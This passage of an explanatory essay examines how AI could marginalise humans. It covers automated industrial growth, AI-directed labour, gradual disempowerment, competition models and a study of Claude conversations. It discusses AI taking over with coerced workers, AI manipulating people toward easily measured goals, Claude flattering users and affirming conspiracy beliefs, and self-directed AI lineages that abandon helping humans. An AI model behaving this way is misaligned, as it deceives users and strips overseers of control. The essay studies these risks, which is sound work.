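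Binder estimates the speed from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such a system can grow when its output becomes its next input. Binder assumes that AI can do any mental work and control robots, but that no new technology is developed after that.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
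|---|---|
| Production methods of 2017, growing as fast as possible | about 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | close to 2 years |

Growth would begin more slowly, because robots and the machine tools to make them are still scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling every week, along with the limits natural resources would impose. Their sequence ends in manufacturing with atomic precision, so the fastest rates would need technology far beyond what Binder assumes.

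Binder's result partly addresses Lee's worry about repairs. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly slow growth, and a robot that wears out ten times as soon costs roughly ten times as much per year of work. But a robot that lasted a week instead of ten years would cost about 500 times as much, far more than the tenfold increase in Binder's result. The calculation also assumes that AI can already do the work, so it doesn't address Lee's other doubts.

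If automated industry doubled every year while the rest of the economy stood still, it would take 6.6 years to grow from a tenth of the size of the rest to ten times its size. If it doubled every two years, it would take 13. Even in an industrial explosion, physical parity could therefore last several times as long as parity in research effort. At one doubling a week, physical parity would last less than seven weeks.

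Binder also thinks the explosion would barely slow if a few tasks still needed humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone released from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That growth takes 4.3 doublings, or between four and nine years at Binder's rates. Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. The argument assumes the released workers live in the right places or will move there.

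### Workers with earpieces

AI may be able to get physical work done before capable robots exist, by directing people. Davidson and MacAskill describe AI-directed human labour as the first phase of an industrial explosion. Cotra and Lee discuss a scenario in which people wear cameras and earpieces, and AI tells each of them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

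Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people such a system would need. Cotra imagines millions of robots and only thousands of humans, who pick things up and put them down where the machines can't. Lee first suggests tens of millions, then says he is sure only that the number is far above thousands. Modern industry needs small amounts of human help in a great many places. If a mine in Chile has one job that robots can't do, someone has to be there to do it.

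Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, and Lee agrees. If the number is 50 million, automating 99% of their work would leave enough for 500,000 people, and getting down to 1,000 would require automating 99.998%. Geography makes the last reductions even harder, because a site that needs only ten minutes of human work a day still needs a person nearby.

The number of people AI needs matters for AI takeover as well as for employment. Cotra points out that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could rely on coerced workers or willing defectors. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count how many people it needs and track how that number falls.

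### Leverage or only employment

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to repair them. Such dependence would give AI a reason to keep people alive and working, though it could still give them no say. Cotra notes that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for key physical tasks.

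To bargain, workers have to be able to refuse work and be hard to replace when they do. AI may need both a technician who alone knows how to keep a chip machine running and a worker who follows instructions through an earpiece, but the technician has more leverage because almost any healthy adult could replace the other worker the next day. People's leverage could therefore shrink as soon as AI learned what the technician knows, years before robots could do the technician's work. A mass refusal might still succeed, but the strikers would depend on the same power stations as the data centres, so cutting the power could hurt them too.

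Governments can bargain on behalf of many workers at once, but they compete with each other. Binder argues that if one country restricted robots, the factories would go to another, which would soon be far richer and better armed. Governments also have reasons to stop needing people. They have long relied on citizens for taxes and soldiers, but a state with automated industry could get its revenue and its army without them, much as some rulers with oil wealth can already ignore their populations.

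Binder thinks the early build-out could draw more people into factories, since investors would be competing for construction workers and machinery. Jobs would be plentiful, and industry couldn't expand without human labour. But those workers would be building the robots and automated factories that could later replace them. Lasting ownership stakes or political guarantees would be easiest to win before they finished, though bargaining might not feel urgent then.

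## How people could lose influence without noticing

People who earn good wages building automated factories may see no reason to bargain over what happens once the factories are built. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies could gradually and permanently lose influence in the same way, even if no AI system plots against them.

### Why institutions serve people

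Kulveit and colleagues observe that markets, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People keep these institutions serving them partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy a product, and partly without trying, because institutions can't function without human work and thought. The researchers think this automatic influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. If AI removes the need for people, the automatic influence disappears and deliberate action becomes less effective too. A strike, for example, achieves little when machines can do the work. AI could also make existing faults worse. If a company already profits from addictive products, an AI system that is better at making money may well make them more addictive.

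Household spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP in pay. A café sells coffee because its customers have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, companies would increasingly produce for whoever still had money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this shift, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. The shift could start before AI was good enough to replace anyone. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and a stronger reason to use AI.

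Culture has depended on people to sustain it. A belief could harm its followers and persist, but one that ruined them usually disappeared when their community failed. AI systems can write, spread and act on ideas themselves, so an ideology could survive the harm it did to people. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney is a mild example of an idea that survives because machines reproduce it easily, since it did little harm and people did most of the spreading.

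Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people to grow their economies. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the main reasons both places became democracies two generations later. If AI replaced officials and police as well as taxpayers and soldiers, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens.

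Oil states come closest to a real test of this idea, because some of their rulers can already ignore their populations. But these rulers still need human soldiers and officials. Norway, meanwhile, was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. These cases suggest that citizens lose most where their institutions were weak before the government stopped needing them.

### How the loss could spread

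Kulveit and colleagues argue that failing institutions can influence healthy ones just as well as healthy institutions can correct failing ones, for example by regulating them. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies with far more money could do the same to weaken limits on AI, and grow richer as a result.

Attempts to protect people in one area can also make them more vulnerable in another. If AI took most jobs and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people's living standards would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Regulating AI-made media would give the state more power over how voters see the world. If voters instead had more direct control over the state, AI-made media could influence it more by persuading them.

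*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each decision that bypasses people weakens their ability to judge the next. Eventually they still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge AI systems' decisions. A parliament could reach this point without changing any rules if its staff stopped learning how to draft laws.

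### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy around them is wealthy.

Suppose a country's total income is 100 and people receive 60, about the share that goes to US workers now. The other 40 goes to companies, which reinvest it, and AI systems gradually take over the investment decisions. Later, people receive 120 and total income is 2,000. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen from 60% to 6%. How long this takes depends on how fast the economy grows.

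| Yearly growth of total income | Years until people's share falls to 6% | Yearly growth of people's income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 101 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 31 | 2.2% |
| 30% | 11 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 4.3 | 17% |

If the economy grew 10% a year, people's income would rise about as fast as average US income has for the last 150 years. Their share of total income would drop below half after two and a half years, but they would see no sign of this in their household budgets or daily lives. Economists would see unusually fast growth, which most people would take as good news.

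Scarce goods could turn this relative loss into an absolute one. If the price of land rose in line with total income, it would be 20 times as high by the end. People with twice their old income could then afford only a tenth as much land. Kulveit and colleagues expect that in such an economy entertainment would be cheap and necessities would become more expensive.

The same pattern could appear outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to the present state of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and reach a wider audience than before, but the cultures have little influence in the countries around them. In government, crime might fall and public services might improve while politicians sign laws that AI systems wrote and few people can understand.

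People need measures other than income, crime and growth to detect a loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. These measures are hard to interpret because nobody knows what value would show that people had lost too much influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for armed forces, where small losses of control might go undetected until commanders had given up their authority.

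### Misleading measures and accumulating damage

In the worked example, the statistics are accurate, but people draw the wrong conclusion from them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a future in which the statistics no longer measure what people think they measure. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help was any good.

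AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime may suppress complaints. Investors may own more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect. At first people notice such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to design the measures too, and that AI also works towards something easy to measure.

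Christiano expects many people to sense that something has gone wrong, but he doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed. Reform movements might aim at the wrong targets. Countries that restricted AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people could argue reasonably on both sides, because living standards really would be rising and the AI systems' aims might look no worse than those of some companies or corrupt officials. The second half of his essay describes a sudden breakdown that could follow from this slow decline.

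Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow process with a sudden end. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a single abrupt event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, lost jobs and declining trust. The weakening could go unnoticed. Suppose a society can survive a shock of size 10, and the worst shock in an ordinary year has size 4. If AI-related harms reduce its strength by 0.5 a year, it survives every crisis for 12 years, but a shock of size 4 destroys it in the thirteenth.

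People in that society would notice the scams and the surveillance. But they might not notice how little strength their institutions had left, because surviving each crisis would look like proof that those institutions still worked. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require AI to replace people in most work, so the damage could begin much earlier than the decline described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

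### Handing over power willingly

People might also give up power because they think AI would use it better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, argues that this could be very good if AI systems reliably pursued human interests, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Insisting that humans make the decisions might one day be like leaving them to a ten-year-old.

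People delegate decisions all the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that this becomes marginalisation only when they permanently lose any realistic way to change the goals, the rules or who has authority. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes keeps that ability as long as the council can overrule the plan and someone still knows how to make another. After twenty years without human planners, the council might still have the legal power to reject the AI's plan but have nobody who could draw up a replacement.

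People could also give AI systems influence out of moral concern. If they came to believe that some of these systems were digital minds that wanted freedom, they might let them own property, earn wages and perhaps vote. Courts could extend some of these rights before any parliament had debated the consequences. Even if the digital minds shared human values, they could come to outweigh humans economically and politically, so humans could be marginalised despite good intentions on both sides.

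Competition could push people in the same direction even if they had doubts. In one scenario from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people use highly capable AI systems that devote more than 99% of what they produce to the systems' own aims. Someone who uses such a system still gets richer than a neighbour who refuses, so each person has a reason to adopt one even as humanity's total share shrinks. People then take up beliefs that justify their choice, such as that AI systems are worthy successors or that nobody needs to care what happens in twenty years.

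### What people hand over in conversations with AI

Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or replace the user's own choices in matters involving personal values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that a conspiracy was watching them, declared their partners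 "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

| What the researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | about 1 in 300 |
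| Moderate or severe potential, conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations on health | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, conversations on software development | under 1% |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of the first kind. The risk was highest when people asked about their own lives and lowest in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

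The most relevant finding for gradual disempowerment is that people can like conversations that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs were also more satisfied than average, while those who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it were much less satisfied. A company that trains its models on such ratings may therefore reward the wrong behaviour. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using it to choose among up to 32 answers did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

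The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. Users talked more about personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or people may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Users may also have had fewer simple mistakes to complain about as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

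The study covers only one company's product, and it can't show what users did afterwards because it looks at each conversation separately. Its classifier is also imprecise for such rare events. More than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but if it wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for two thirds of the 0.076%. The figure could also be too low, because many people who were misled would never return to say so.

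These results are even further from showing that people could lose control over an economy or a state. Someone can follow bad relationship advice and still vote, work and own a house. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams let AI make the value judgements, important work will reflect human values less. The study doesn't test this, but it does show that some people let AI make decisions that they could still make themselves.

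### Owners and honest advisers

The strongest argument that humans would keep control is that they would own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that the income would then go to owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, copying the systems would drive those wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. Owners would also decide what culture to pay for. In the worked example, if people owned the companies, they would also control the remaining 94% of income, so humanity's share would never fall.

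That argument is a better reason to think humanity as a whole would keep its influence than to think most people would. Ownership is very unequal, and the notes themselves predict that wealth and power will concentrate in a few hands. If a thousand people owned nearly everything, some humans would still rule, but almost everyone else would have lost their influence.

Ownership may not guarantee control either. In a reply to the notes, Kulveit observes that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so relying on ownership means relying even more on the state. He also compares future owners to the British king, who has almost no say in what His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in tax or how the government spends it. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which held much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to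 entrepreneurs. Shareholders who let AI run their companies could likewise keep an income while losing any real say in how those companies are run.

The notes' other main argument is that honest AI systems would warn people that they were losing power. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI systems told them that current policies would lead them to lose power, they would have strong reason to cooperate, and the group would be small enough for an agreement to be possible. A slow decline would also leave time for millions of AI researchers to work on the problem. The notes' rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

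Kulveit asks whose interests those AI systems would represent. If the US government's AI served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Even honest advice helps only if people want to hear it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. The ratings Sharma and colleagues studied give that worry some support, although the low rate of severe cases suggests flattery hasn't become the norm.

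These replies weaken the case for honest advisers but don't refute it, because leaders have far more reason to demand the truth about their own power than a lonely user has to question a comforting answer. Honest advisers would therefore make it less likely that every human would lose influence without noticing. They would be much less help to people who neither own AI companies nor run governments, since an adviser can tell these people that they are losing influence without giving them any way to stop it.

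History also gives reason to doubt that power would transfer quietly. Another reply to the notes rejects the comparison with kings, because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. British monarchs peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after these events.

### Resistance and the social singularity

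In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual decline treat people as onlookers. In both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper, harms feed one another and hardly anything counteracts them. Past technological change provoked organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The workers threatened today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

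AI could also divide societies rather than make them complacent. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. Personal relationships with AI could strengthen both sides, as some people become attached to their AI companions and defend them, while others resent systems that tell them how to live.

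Countries would not all follow the same path. The European Union has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the US, and China's government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička thinks such differences make a single worldwide decline unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition between countries puts the cautious ones at a disadvantage. But that pressure takes time to work, and if one country became richer but less free, others may be as inclined to avoid its example as to follow it.

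People also respond to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it fails even if it was sound. Jedlička applies this to the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond recognition. He uses the term "social singularity" for a change in society, caused by the expectation of that point, that is large enough to redirect the development or use of AI. This could happen before the technology arrives, and might even prevent it from arriving. A protest or a new regulation counts only if it has an effect on that scale.

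US votes on data centres in November 2026 gave both sides some evidence. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of them proposing restrictions on data centres. The industry lost almost all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

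These votes are evidence against the view that the public is passive. They also show that people can obstruct AI without first noticing a loss of political influence, since a higher electricity bill is reason enough. But a company that loses a vote in one town can often build in another, and a vote on a building doesn't stop other organisations in the town from letting AI make their decisions. The voters defended their interests through ordinary local democracy, without needing shares in AI companies or an AI adviser. Local democracy still works partly because companies need land, power and permission.

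Some resistance has also come from within the AI industry, where several leaders asked for a slower pace in autumn 2026. But METR estimated that same autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. So the social singularity, as Jedlička defines it, has not happened. He accepts that current protests, including hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and screenwriters' strikes, are too small to halt the spread of AI.

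Revolt doesn't guarantee that people keep their influence either. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and Jedlička acknowledges that a government could suppress an uprising and strengthen the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make protest much less effective. Automated forces would require large numbers of capable robots or drones, which most governments don't have yet, so in an early conflict governments would still rely on human police, soldiers and taxpayers. A revolt that began only after people's incomes collapsed might come too late.

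### Whether slow means years or decades

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no timetable, but it quotes a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement about a much worse outcome than marginalisation, but it shows that someone can expect a gradual process to finish within about a decade.

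The best reason to expect a longer process is that culture and law change slowly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that people would come to accept their own deaths without many decades of cultural change. Attitudes usually shift that far only after older generations die, and AI-designed medicine might let older people live much longer. Constitutions are also slow to change, but *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a loss of power that leaves votes and formal authority in place, so people could lose influence even while the constitution stays the same.

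The economic side could move faster. In the worked example, people's share of income fell to a tenth of its original level when total income grew 20-fold. That much growth would take a century at today's rates, but only four to nine years if output doubled every one to two years, as in Binder's calculations for fully automated industry. At an intermediate rate of 10% to 30% a year, it would take 11 to 31 years. That range seems the most reasonable reading of "slow", counting from when AI can do most work and companies are free to use it. It would be longer if adoption took decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

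Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently without warning. The speed of the decline affects whether that unrest, or an ordinary election, could still change the outcome. A country that votes every four years would hold two or three elections during an 11-year decline, and seven or eight during a 31-year decline.

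## Whether two competing populations can last side by side

A country can vote to change course during a decline, but its people and machines would still need land, energy and materials afterwards. Ecologists have studied this kind of competition for a century. Their standard model gives an exact condition for two populations to last side by side and, when that condition fails, the rate at which the weaker one shrinks.

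### The equations for two competitors

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra published the model in the 1920s. If *H* is the number of humans and *A* the number of AI systems, it consists of two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = *rH* × (1 − (*H* + *aA*)/*K*)

d*A*/d*t* = *gA* × (1 − (*A* + *bH*)/*L*)

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Humans multiply at rate *r* when they have plenty of room, and AI systems at rate *g*. *K* is the humans' carrying capacity, the number of humans the available resources could support if there were no AI systems, and *L* is the carrying capacity for AI systems without humans. *a* compares the room one AI system takes from humans with the room one more human would take. If an AI system uses half as much of what people need as a person does, *a* is 0.5. In the same way, *b* measures how much room one human takes from AI systems.

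Two populations can coexist stably if each would recover after becoming rare. Suppose that very few humans are left and AI systems have reached *L*. The first equation then gives humans a positive growth rate only if *aL* < *K*. By the same reasoning, AI systems recover from rarity only if *bK* < *L*. Dividing both conditions by *KL* gives

*a*/*K* < 1/*L* and *b*/*L* < 1/*K*

Each additional AI system reduces human growth in proportion to *a*/*K* and AI growth in proportion to 1/*L*. Both populations can last only if each limits its own growth more than the other's. The populations then settle at *H* = (*K* − *aL*)/(1 − *ab*) and *A* = (*L* − *bK*)/(1 − *ab*).

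If only one condition holds, the population that can recover from rarity drives out the other. *Synthetic Ecosystems* explains that if neither holds, either population can exclude the other, and the winner depends on their relative starting numbers.

Permanent parity is therefore possible in this model, within limits. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and carrying capacities are equal, humans and AI systems settle at equal numbers. If AI's capacity is 1.5 times the humans', AI systems end up four times as numerous; at 1.75 times, they are ten times as numerous, and at twice, humans die out. At any level of overlap, a larger AI capacity makes it harder for humans to survive. If AI's capacity were a million times the humans', humans would last only if each AI system took up less than a millionth of the room a person does.

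### Gause's experiments

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested such equations on *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He put five individuals of *P. caudatum* in half a cubic centimetre of food solution and counted them every day. With unlimited room, each could have produced about 2.3 more a day. The population levelled off at about 375 on the fourth day, when crowding was preventing 98% of that potential growth.

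When *P. caudatum* shared a tube with a related species, *P. aurelia*, it led at first and then died out, but it survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* attributes the difference to food, since the first two species mainly ate floating bacteria while *P. bursaria* mainly ate yeast. Biologists call the first result competitive exclusion. Two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way can't both persist in constant conditions if one has even a slight advantage.

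In *gauseR*, Mühlbauer, Schulze and colleagues (2020) fitted the equations to 24 days of data from the mixture of *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia*. The curves matched the counts closely, and each species slowed both its own growth and the other's.

The species that multiplied faster lost in that mixture. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found in *The influence of biologically conditioned media* that *P. caudatum* had the higher growth rate, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Either species could have the advantage, depending on whether fast feeding or resistance to waste mattered more. The growth rates *r* and *g* also don't appear in the conditions for coexistence. So how fast companies can copy AI systems affects how soon those systems fill the room available to them, but whether humans last depends on the overlap and the two capacities, which laws could change.

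Outside the laboratory, exclusion is less common than the model suggests. Many species of plankton live together on a few shared resources, probably in part because conditions keep changing. *Synthetic Ecosystems* notes that competitors can also survive together if they spread only locally. That would protect humans less, because software can move between data centres on different continents in minutes.

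### How a small advantage slows replacement

If humans and AI systems needed exactly the same resources in the same amounts, *a* and *b* would both be 1. Stable coexistence would then require each capacity to be larger than the other, which is impossible. If the capacities were equal, any mixture could last, but nothing would restore it after a disturbance. If they differed, the side with the larger capacity would win, and the size of its advantage would determine how long this took.

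Suppose the human population grows by 2% a year when it has room (*r* = 0.02), and AI systems multiply fast enough to fill any free room, which keeps the total number close to *L*. The human population then changes at a yearly rate of 0.02 × (1 − *L*/*K*). The time constant in the table is the time it takes to fall to 37% of its starting level.

| AI's capacity compared with humans' | Yearly rate of human decline | Time constant | Time for humans to halve |
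|---|---|---|---|
| 5% larger | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years |
| 50% larger | 1% | 100 years | 69 years |
| Twice as large | 2% | 50 years | 35 years |
| Ten times as large | 18% | 5.6 years | 3.9 years |

With a 5% advantage, AI systems take about 2,300 years to go from one for every ten humans to ten for every human. With a tenfold advantage, they reach nine for every human simply by filling unused capacity. The period of parity then lasts only as long as that growth, which would take less than a year and a half at the 25-fold yearly rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated for AI research effort.

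Starting out nearly equal to AI gives humans little protection if the gap widens. Suppose AI's capacity starts 5% larger than the humans' and then grows by 10% a year, as companies build power stations and find ways to run AI on less energy. The number of humans would halve in under 19 years, instead of the 693 years it would take if the gap stayed at 5%.

These figures are only a rough guide to human populations. Many people have few children for reasons other than a shortage of food or land. The faster declines would also involve early deaths. If births stopped altogether and people still lived to about 80, a stable population would shrink by little more than 1% a year at first, so a decline of 18% a year would mean famine or war. The equations are easier to apply to the shares of land and energy that each side uses, because those can change without anyone dying.

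### Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe

Neanderthals and modern humans were much closer to equals than the species in the last row of that table. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years until they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024). In their last few thousand years, they met and interbred with modern humans. Recent fossil finds suggest that the two may have shared Europe for as long as 5,000 to 6,000 years.

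The overlap in any one region was shorter. *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap* (Djakovic, Key and Soressi, 2022) estimates when modern humans first appeared in France and northern Spain and when Neanderthals died out there. It uses statistics because archaeologists are unlikely to find the first or last member of a group. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) compares the dates of the tool styles associated with each species. The styles overlapped by at least 3,300 years in the upper Danube basin and hardly at all in northern Europe. The study links coexistence to the number of plant-eating animals the land could support.

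In the model, a small advantage could have produced such a slow replacement. If the Neanderthals of France and northern Spain declined a thousandfold over those 1,400 to 2,900 years, they shrank by about 0.25% to 0.5% a year. With complete overlap and *r* at 0.02, a capacity roughly 12% to 25% larger than theirs would have been enough to cause this. Nobody knows their real numbers, and climate may have contributed. At that pace, a group would have lost only 7% to 14% of its members in 30 years, which the people living through it could easily have missed.

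Two populations can live in the same region for a hundred generations without being in balance, as Neanderthals and modern humans did. Their case is a poor guide to how long AI would take to marginalise humans, because neither species could copy trained adults or double its capacity within a few years. Neanderthals also partly merged with modern humans, and between 2% and 3% of the ancestry of people outside Africa still comes from Neanderthals.

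### Why helping humans could pay

In Lotka and Volterra's competition equations, each population can only hinder the other. Lo and Zhao also let the two populations help each other, which makes their model a better test of Butler's hope that machines would be kind to the people they needed. They count AI in instances, each a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of an AI model. Instances that share heritable behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

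Each AI instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health work. A self-directed instance spends everything on copying itself, so it multiplies faster in normal times. But instances in a lineage share model weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power shortage can stop them all at once. People then choose which instances to restore, and if they prefer those that helped, aligned instances are more likely to recover.

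Suppose helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, a shared failure happens in one generation out of 20, and people restore all the aligned instances (those that help) and no others. A lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. One that always helps survives intact but grows 10% less in each of the other 19 generations. One in which half the instances help grows only 5% less in those generations and loses half its members in the failure. After 20 generations, this mixed lineage is 40% larger than the one that always helps, so natural selection favours a mixture.

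The share of aligned instances that grows fastest in the long run is

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1)

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, and *s* is how accurately people target their help: they restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The formula applies when *s* is above one half. The last symbol, *h*, compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with the humans' ability to restore it. The table uses the same costs and failure rate as the example.

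| Accuracy of human targeting | AI's own restoration ability, compared with humans' | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 50% |
| 95% | none | 45% |
| 80% | none | 18% |
| 74% or less | none | 0 |
| 100% | 20% | 31% |
| 95% | 20% | 24% |
| 100% | 53% or more | 0 |

Lo and Zhao's two thresholds are in the rows that end in zero. Helping brings AI no advantage if people can't tell helpful AI from the rest well enough, even when AI depends on them completely. The same is true if AI can restore itself well enough, even when people judge perfectly. AI can cross this second threshold before it matches humans at repair. When failures happen in only one generation out of 50, no alignment survives once its repair ability reaches about a fifth of the humans'.

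Rewards in normal times can do more than rescue after failures. If people identify helpful instances with 95% accuracy and helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, selection favours complete alignment when people add about 11% to the normal growth of the instances they reward. This seems to be the model's most practical lesson, because people can reward good service every day but can't count on disasters to favour helpful AI.

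### How the incentive could disappear

AI lineages could invest in their own repair instead of helping people. With 95% accuracy, a 10% cost and the human ability to restore an instance set at 1, each unit of resources spent on helping brings nine units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair brings only eight, the fastest-growing lineage spends nothing on self-repair. If better technology raises that return to ten, the fastest-growing lineage stops helping. Steady technical improvement can therefore remove all of the benefit to people at once, when the return on self-repair passes nine.

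Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can provide only a fixed amount of restoration, and AI's own ability to restore each instance starts at 5% of theirs. Once the AI population has grown about elevenfold, people can do so little for each instance that helping is no longer worthwhile, even with perfect targeting. If the AI population doubled every year, this would take about three and a half years.

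People could also undermine the arrangement themselves. Checking how AI behaves takes effort, but someone who never checks may benefit just as much from the helpful systems that other people's checks encourage. In the model, natural selection then removes the people who check. Checking can survive if it brings them some private benefit, but only if enough people check to begin with. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait. This is the least realistic part of their account, because a parliament can pay inspectors out of taxes.

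### Helpful AI that doesn't help enough

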